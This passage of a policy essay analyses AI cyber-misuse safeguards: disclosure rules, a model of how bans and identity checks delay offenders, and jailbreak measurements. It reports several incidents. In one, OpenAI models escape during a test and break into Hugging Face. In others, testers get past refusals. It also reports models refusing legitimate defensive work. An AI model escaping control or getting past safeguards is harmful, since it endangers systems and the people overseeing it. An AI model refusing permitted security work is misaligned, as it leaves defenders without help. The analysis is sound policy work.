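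OpenAI disclosed the breach voluntarily. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement about it, according to KQED. OpenAI also limited the outside investigation by METR and Redwood. They covered 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. California's attorney general has opened his own investigation. OpenAI opposed Wiener's first bill but now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

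Even with a perfect definition, the public would learn little from these reports, because they go through a confidential channel, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Until the state starts publishing anonymised summaries in 2027, outsiders cannot tell whether a year had no incidents or whether nobody reported them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying.

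A lower threshold would help most if it covered near misses, such as an escape that harms nobody or a large misuse campaign that the provider interrupts. Developers would send more reports, but only a few companies train frontier models, so the state would receive far fewer than the 12,600 a day that banks file. The burden would fall mainly on the companies, which would have to admit failures that competitors and plaintiffs might use.

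### Flaws in other people's software

The models in the Hugging Face incident got out through a software flaw that nobody had reported. Vulnerability reporting rules are meant to ensure that the people who can repair such flaws learn about them. These rules mostly apply to the companies that make the software.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of global turnover, whichever is higher.

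This duty covers only exploited vulnerabilities, which limits it a great deal. If a bank's security team uses Mythos to find an unknown flaw in a web server, and there is no evidence of an attack, the server's manufacturer does not have to report the flaw under that rule. The same is probably true of most of the 129,000 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's partners found between April and July. The act's other requirements still oblige the manufacturer to handle vulnerabilities properly, but most of them do not apply until December 2027.

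China's rule is wider. Since September 2021, companies that supply network products there have had 48 hours to report any flaw they learn of to the industry ministry, whether or not anybody has exploited it. The rules also bar people from sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's manufacturer. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found evidence that these reports reached the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Requiring companies to report flaws before a fix exists can therefore help a government's hackers as well as its defenders.

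Mandatory reporting can put an honest finder in an awkward position. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in a vast number of programs, and told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains it. That is what most security researchers would recommend. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

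### A report has to beat the attacker

The Log4j case also shows how little a prompt report can achieve by itself. The engineer wrote to Apache on 24 November. Apache announced a fix about two weeks later, but security companies afterwards found traces of attacks from 1 December. Organisations then had to find out which of their programs contained Log4j before they could update them, and some took months.

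A vulnerability report protects a user only if the maintainer produces a fix and the user installs it before an attacker uses the flaw. If the fix takes 30 days and installation another 20, an attacker who finds the flaw on day 35 still has 15 days to use it. Cutting the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 24 would save only two days, while a faster fix or automatic updates could save weeks.

AI can shorten all of these times. It helps maintainers write fixes, but it also helps attackers compare a program before and after an update to work out what the update repaired. Publishing a fix can therefore help attackers exploit the flaw before users install it.

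AI has also given maintainers more reports to read. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data transfer tool curl, said in July 2025 that only about 5% of that year's security reports to the project described real vulnerabilities. Chatbots had invented some of the others. Curl stopped paying bounties in early 2026. Better models produce fewer false reports, but a volunteer who receives reports of 50 real flaws in a week still has to fix them one at a time. Finders save maintainers more time by testing the flaw and including a working fix than by reporting it quickly.

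For flaws that nobody is exploiting yet, the AI companies' own policies matter more than the EU's reporting rule. Anthropic normally gives a maintainer 90 days before it publishes details of a flaw Claude has found. OpenAI's June 2025 policy set no fixed date for publication by default, which gives maintainers more time but less pressure to act. Project Glasswing asks partners to share lessons where possible, which is much weaker than a duty to report each flaw by a deadline.

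Publishing a vulnerability on a fixed deadline can alert attackers before a fix is ready. Without a deadline, a slow company can leave its customers exposed for years. Ninety days is a common compromise in the security industry. It dates from a time when an expert needed weeks to find a serious flaw, so an attacker was less likely to find the same one in the meantime.

### A list of unfixed flaws is worth stealing

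When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unfixed. Anyone with a list of such vulnerabilities has many ways to break into other people's computers.

Attackers have targeted these lists before. In 2015, Mozilla discovered that an intruder had broken into the private part of its bug tracker and read reports of 53 severe flaws in its products, including the Firefox browser. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of them by the time the intruder got access. The intruder could have used the other ten, and Mozilla believed somebody had used one to attack Firefox users.

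Governments lose such secrets too. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows for its own use until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's tools and published them in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier. In May, the WannaCry attack used the flaw against computers that still lacked the fix and disrupted hospitals across England.

In a 2023 open letter about the Cyber Resilience Act, dozens of security experts warned that requiring reports within 24 hours would give many government agencies a running list of unfixed flaws. The final law lets the national team that first receives a report delay passing it on if wider sharing would be too risky. The first warning also needs less technical detail than later reports. These limits are useful, but the best protection is to fix the flaws so that the list stays short.

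The same risk applies to AI providers. A log of a security team's usage may contain flaws the model found and code to exploit them, so a thief who copies the log would get these as well as private conversations.

### Who will never file a report

A criminal who uses an AI model to find a flaw wants to sell it or use it, and reporting it would destroy its value. Deadlines and fines don't change this, since someone planning a break-in already faces prison. The EU rule applies to manufacturers rather than attackers, and a manufacturer may not know about the flaw until after the attack. China's 48-hour reporting duty also falls on suppliers.

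The AI provider may be the only honest party that knows what flaw an attacker has found. If it bans a user for preparing an attack, the usage log may still show the target and the flaw. The provider can then warn the target and report the flaw to the software's maintainer, which could protect thousands of other organisations even if the user returns with a new account the same day. Neither the California law nor the EU's vulnerability rule clearly requires the provider to do this. The provider also has to find the conversation first, and under zero data retention it may not have a copy.

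## How much delay the safeguards buy, and at what cost

The delay a ban causes depends on how quickly the banned person can get another working account and how likely that account is to last until they finish the job. Identity checks make it slower to get a new account, and monitoring shortens the time each account lasts. Providers rarely publish figures for either effect, so the numbers in the following model are invented to illustrate how the two safeguards combine. They don't estimate what any company achieves.

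### An illustrative model of delay

Let *r* be the number of days an offender needs to get a working account, and *s* the probability that the account stays open long enough to finish the task. Suppose that each replacement also takes *r* days, that *s* is the same for every account, and that the task itself is quick. The offender then needs 1 ÷ *s* accounts on average, so the expected time to finish is *r* ÷ *s* days.

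With *s* at 0.2, one account in five survives, so the offender needs five on average. Getting them takes 15 days if each takes three days, and 150 days if each takes 30.

| Safeguards | *r* | *s* | Expected time | Expected time if an unguarded model arrives on day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, but sign-up needs only an email address | 0.1 days | 0.2 | Half a day | Half a day |
| Strict identity check, no monitoring | 30 days | 1 | 30 days | 30 days |
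| Monitoring and a light identity check | 3 days | 0.2 | 15 days | 15 days |
| Monitoring and a strict identity check | 30 days | 0.2 | 150 days | 111 days |

Identity checks and monitoring each cause little delay on their own. If a service monitors accounts but doesn't check identities, an offender who is banned can quickly open a new account. A strict identity check delays the offender only once if nobody monitors the account afterward.

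The last column accounts for offenders who stop opening accounts once an open-weight model can do the same work. It uses a figure of 180 days for this, roughly the current gap between open and closed models. By then an offender has had time for six accounts, and 74% of offenders will have succeeded with one of them. The other 26% download the open model, which brings the average wait down from 150 days to about 111. An offender who starts three months later has only 90 days until the open model arrives, and waits about 73 days on average.

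Averages hide a lot of luck, too. Even with the strictest safeguards in the table, one offender in five succeeds with the first account.

The value of *s* also depends on how long the task takes. If a provider has a 10% chance of catching an account on each day of misuse, the account has about a 21% chance of surviving a 15-day task. Shortening the task to two days raises that chance to 81% and, with *r* at 30, cuts the expected time from 146 days to 37. An AI agent that does weeks of work in a day or two therefore makes monitoring less effective, even if the daily chance of detection stays the same. In the GAO tests, the covert investigators needed less than 12 hours on each platform.

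An offender can also open five accounts at once, which gives a 67% chance that at least one survives and cuts the expected time from 150 days to about 45. This takes five identities at a time and works only if the provider fails to link the accounts. Banned users also keep the answers they already have, so they have less left to do with the next account.

### Hours to defeat a safeguard

The best public measurements are of a different delay, the time an expert needs to make a model answer forbidden requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert searched each for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, in this case about biology. Finding one took 10 minutes on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long.

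The expert got past the earlier model's safeguards so quickly because they could use a weakness that was already public. For the later model, the expert had to invent a new method. It may therefore take seven hours only for the first person who succeeds. If that person publishes the method, everyone else may again need just minutes to get past the safeguards, until the company fixes the weakness.

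Seven hours is a short delay, even for the first person. The safeguard probably has a larger effect by reducing the number of people who can get past it at all, since the institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts. How much longer is unknown, and the figures would not include novices who give up.

The improvement was also uneven. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and these jailbreaks were usually easier to find outside biology. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In a public competition the institute helped analyse, a model's general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The effort a company put into its defences seemed to matter much more.

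The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute's testers got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. That is close to the earlier figure for biology, but because the subjects differ, the comparison doesn't show whether safeguards improved in between.

Money is another way to measure the obstacle. In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed between models by a factor of more than 100. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Having to spend $14,000 would deter most casual offenders, but an organised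 gang could easily pay it.

An offender who doesn't care which model they use will choose the least protected one that is good enough. If one company raises the offender's cost from $140 to $14,000 but a capable rival's model still costs $140 to misuse, the offender loses only the time it takes to switch.

### How much time before an open model catches up

The gap between open and closed models limits all these delays, and it has narrowed. For cyber tasks, AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, but put it at four to seven months in mid-2026. In the illustrative model, the strictest safeguards delay an offender by an average of 134 days if the gap is ten months, and by 89 days if it is four.

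Open models can also be cheaper. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, the best open model it tested. The attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although that model did not get as far. Refusals barely interfered with the open models. DeepSeek's occasionally declined a task, but AISI got past this by asking again.

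The size of the gap depends on the task. On short exercises, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. On the long simulated attacks, it matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because this result comes from fewer tests.

In July, defenders still had more time on the hardest tasks. That month AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to release the weights. CAISI (2026) reported how far several models got in exploiting 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest closed models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, and Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

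Kimi K3 did better on the simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route through it, so a well-run company should be harder to attack. CAISI nevertheless concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself once somebody gave it a way in.

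Restrictions on the strongest closed models could still delay someone who needed a new exploit for a modern browser. They could do much less to delay someone breaking into a neglected website, because models that anyone can download could already do some of that work.

### The attacks on South Korean banks

A campaign against South Korean financial companies in late September and early October 2026 illustrates how little a single provider's safeguards may do to protect such targets. *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published by the American security company CrowdStrike on 7 October, described the attacker's computers and confirmed that data had been stolen. ARTEX is a free, open-source program for automated penetration testing. It has no AI model of its own and connects to whichever one the user chooses.

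In *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, Coker (2026) reports that the attacker mainly used a DeepSeek model. The attacker also ran sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, using models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and from xAI, the maker of Grok. Because Claude Code can run on other companies' models, finding it on an attacker's computer doesn't prove that the attacker used Claude. CrowdStrike found that this attacker also used Claude, for instance to ask where people sell stolen Korean data.

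Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) reported that CrowdStrike believed the suspect was probably a 26-year-old in southern China who wanted money. If so, the suspect was using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The identification is uncertain, and a man who answered the phone number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter.

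Shinhan Bank said the attack on it had compromised the data of about 25,000 customers, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported 40,000 people affected. By 22 October, regulators had confirmed incidents at 16 financial companies involving about 100,000 people, though more than one attacker may have been responsible.

Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, reports that CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers replied "All of it" when asked what AI had done for this relatively unskilled attacker. The AI had found weaknesses in websites and exploited them through their databases, which used to take specialist knowledge. This is a strong claim from a company that sells protection against such attacks, but CrowdStrike had the attacker's session records to base it on.

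If Anthropic had banned the attacker on the first day, they would still have had the free tool and at least three other companies' models. The ban might have made the work somewhat worse or less convenient. Nobody has tested how the campaign would have gone without Claude, so the case shows that substitutes were available, but not that Claude's help was worthless. For tasks this easy, though, the cap in the model may already be close to zero.

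CrowdStrike traced the suspect without an identity check. The attacker had left folders of chat histories and settings open on the internet, and in one session had asked for a CV containing personal details. In *Papers at the Front Door*, Avis (2026) argues that no register of AI users would have worked better, since the suspect was "hiding behind nothing at all". That is fair for this suspect, but a more careful attacker would not have left the folders open, and investigators would then have needed account records much more.

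### A crackdown on chemical suppliers

Economists have measured a similar delay in the drug trade. In 1995, the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that supplied more than half of the precursors (starting chemicals) for methamphetamine made in the country. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia studied the effects in *The War on Drugs* (2009), mostly with data from California.

The price of the drug tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines halved, and use among people under arrest fell by 55%. But the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests had almost returned to theirs within 18 months.

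Those 18 months were valuable because the drug did less harm to its users while it was scarce. The crackdown had less effect on other people's safety. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, which many people blame on the drug.

An AI provider should probably expect a shorter delay than the drug agency got. Drug makers use up their chemicals, so losing a supplier hurts them until they find another. A person who has downloaded a model can keep using it indefinitely, and one who has learned a jailbreak can share it for free. But the market for the strongest AI models is more concentrated than the chemical market, with only a few companies selling them. If those companies all tightened their checks at the same time, an offender who needed one of their models would have no better alternative for several months.

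### What defenders can do with the time

The UK AI Security Institute calls the interval between a new capability and its misuse an adaptation buffer. The buffer's value depends first on the kind of harm. A fraud gang that loses its tools for a month steals less that year, even if it later returns to full strength. But someone planning a single theft may steal just as much after a month's delay, unless the target has changed by then.

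For software, the most useful change is to install fixes. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after fixes became available to repair half of the critical vulnerabilities on a US government list. If they repaired a constant share of the remaining vulnerabilities each day, a 15-day delay would let them repair 17% before the attacker was ready, and a 111-day delay would let them repair 75%. The figures predate the latest AI tools, which may have sped up repairs, and some organisations never install a fix.

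Defenders can also use the time to build protections that work against more than one attack, such as better backups or a network that stops an intruder from moving between departments. These can take months to install, so a two-week delay would hardly help.

Bans may also lead to arrests, since offenders can make a mistake each time they open a new account. Suppose that after each ban the offender is arrested or gives up with probability *g*. The share of offenders who eventually finish is then *s* ÷ (1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *g*)). With *s* at 0.2, 71% finish if *g* is 0.1, but only a third do if *g* is 0.5. Making people start again can therefore prevent some misuse as well as delay it, especially by casual offenders, who give up most easily.

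Delay helps only if defenders use the time. Microsoft had published a fix almost two months before the WannaCry attack, but the attack still harmed hospitals that had not installed it. In South Korea, attackers got into several companies through systems for employees and loan brokers rather than the main banking systems. Meyers told Moon that companies that tested only their main systems would have left the others exposed. Another six months without AI-assisted attacks would not have helped a bank that had no plans to check its brokers' website.

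### When a safeguard stops the wrong person

Safeguards that delay misuse also hinder honest users, probably security workers most of all. In *The safety penalty* (2026), David Bianco of Cisco Talos uses the title term for every case in which a model refuses legitimate defensive work, such as explaining what a piece of malware does, and an analyst has to do it by hand.

His main example is Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models broke into during a test in July. Hugging Face's staff asked their usual cloud model to analyse the evidence, but it refused. They switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run themselves, but this delayed their response. The attacking models were running without cyber safeguards, so they did not face the same obstacle.

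Hugging Face recovered because its business is hosting open models. A hospital with two IT staff would have had no such fallback. The vetted-access programmes can help organisations that join in advance, but even the two days Anthropic aims for on its lowest tier is a long time to wait while an intruder is copying files. Every organisation that relies on a cloud model for emergencies should probably test it on a realistic incident beforehand. Bianco recommends tracking how often a model refuses and keeping a fallback ready.

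Attackers face some of this penalty too, although Bianco claims they face none. They may avoid refusals by using open models, but in July those models were still much worse than the best closed ones at writing difficult exploits. This gave an advantage to defenders with approved access to the best model. Those without approval had to choose between a strong model that refused their requests and a weaker one that attackers could also use.

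*Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article from July, reports more everyday problems described by security researchers. Some said a model could answer a request in full one day, give a shortened answer the next, and refuse it on another, even after they had passed the provider's checks. An employee of a smartphone component maker said the model stopped as soon as it recognised a security task.

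Refusing to help with exploits can also leave defenders unsure which flaws to fix first. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, pointed out that it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. Some flaws can't be reached in practice or depend on a rare configuration. A team that can't test them may spend a week fixing a harmless flaw while a serious one goes unfixed.

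Some of the researchers used AI only to explain unfamiliar code or write small helper programs, and did not find the filters much of an obstacle. Others would have preferred local models even with looser safeguards, because an unknown vulnerability can be worth millions of dollars and they did not want to send the details to any outside company.

Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, thought the restrictions were pushing law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open models. That would undermine a policy meant to favour defenders. It would also make monitoring less useful, because the provider would no longer see the normal work of honest experts, which could help it recognise abnormal work. Thompson's view is an impression from the industry, though, and nobody appears to have counted how many people have switched.

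### Waiting and being left out

Review queues delay honest applicants even when they are approved. Suppose 1,000 genuine testers each wait two weeks for approval, and the same check delays one offender by 150 days. The testers wait 14,000 days in total. The check may still be worthwhile, because the testers can do other work in the meantime and the offender might have caused enormous damage. But its value depends heavily on how many offenders there are and how much the lack of access slows the testers down, and providers publish neither figure.

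The checks also delay some people more than others. An established firm can assign somebody to collect contracts and certificates, while a freelancer has to stop paid work to do it. Some people cannot pass at all. Students and independent researchers rarely have a company registration or clients who will vouch for them, so they are excluded from the higher cyber tiers however skilled they are. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Few of them would apply for access to do security testing, but a refugee with a computer science degree might.

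OpenAI also requires a physical security key. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* notes that people cannot buy suitable keys in some countries, which could keep whole regions from using the strongest models. People with limited vision or dexterity may struggle to use the keys. Companies have to buy them, send them to staff and replace lost ones.

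The keys also work badly with automation. If every request needed a key, a person would have to be present, so a program that scans code at night could not run. Asking for the key only at login avoids this but leaves stolen sessions usable. Forrester suggests software passkeys tied to one device and continuous checks on how someone uses the account. These would be more convenient but would probably protect less against a thief who controls the user's computer.

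These burdens can delay honest researchers longer than offenders. An honest researcher without the required documents will wait indefinitely, because they could get access only by lying or using someone else's account. An offender is willing to do both and may get access within a week.

### Who decides who is a defender?

Every programme that vets its users lets the provider decide whose security work is legitimate. Avis objects to the whole arrangement, in which a company checks people's identities, monitors them afterwards, and consults the US government on the most powerful access. She suspects that fear of AI-assisted crime and of Chinese competitors will make identity checks for everyone seem natural. She also cites the view that AI companies have an obvious interest in protecting their lead, whatever they say about security.

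Anthropic has a more specific conflict of interest, because it sells its own code scanner and also decides which security companies may build products on the model behind it. It may well decide fairly, but a rejected competitor would have trouble telling whether the decision was made for security or commercial reasons. OpenAI's support staff cannot explain or override a failed identity check, so a rejected applicant there has little basis for contesting the result.

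The US export order that cut off Fable 5 in June gives foreign defenders another reason to worry. A European power company that relies on American approval to investigate an attack could lose that approval for reasons unrelated to its conduct. Keeping an open model in reserve is a sensible precaution, even if the model is weaker.

### How the providers reply

Anthropic and OpenAI accept that their safeguards block some legitimate work, and their main answer is to give vetted users more access. According to Antipov, Anthropic wants to stop ransomware and mass data theft without cutting researchers off from dual-use abilities. OpenAI bases access on the person's identity, organisation, work and account security. It promises approved users fewer refusals but does not promise to eliminate them.

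The companies have also loosened some restrictions. The researchers complained in July, before Anthropic opened its strongest cyber models to individual applicants in October, so a few of them may now have the access they wanted. Anthropic had already reduced unnecessary blocks in biology. But wider access doesn't stop approved users from getting different answers on different days, which may be as bad as a refusal for someone in the middle of an incident.

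Critics say determined offenders will simply use an open model, and the providers' best response is that this takes time. The UK AI Security Institute expects the cost of building a model with any given ability to keep falling, which makes it very hard to ensure that every such model has safeguards, but it argues that strong protection on the most capable and widely used models can still postpone cheap, general access to a dangerous ability. The Kimi K3 results support this for difficult exploits, at least as of July, while the South Korean attacks are evidence against it for easy targets.

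That suggests concentrating the strictest checks on abilities that open models lack. Once a free model can do a task as well, an identity check mainly inconveniences people who follow the rules, although a log may still help the police. Providers could review each restriction whenever a strong open model comes out, and lift those that no longer delay anyone. They would need to be careful, because a closed model may still be faster or easier for a novice to use even when an open one can do the same work.

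The providers have a weaker answer to the question of who decides on applications. Government review of the most sensitive applications adds a second opinion, but it doesn't help a foreign applicant who distrusts that government. Accreditation by independent professional bodies would help more, and Anthropic already accepts it as evidence from testing firms. Rejected applicants could also get written reasons and an appeal to someone outside the company. Appeals would lengthen the queue, and full reasons might teach impostors what to fake next time, so the company would have to leave out some details.
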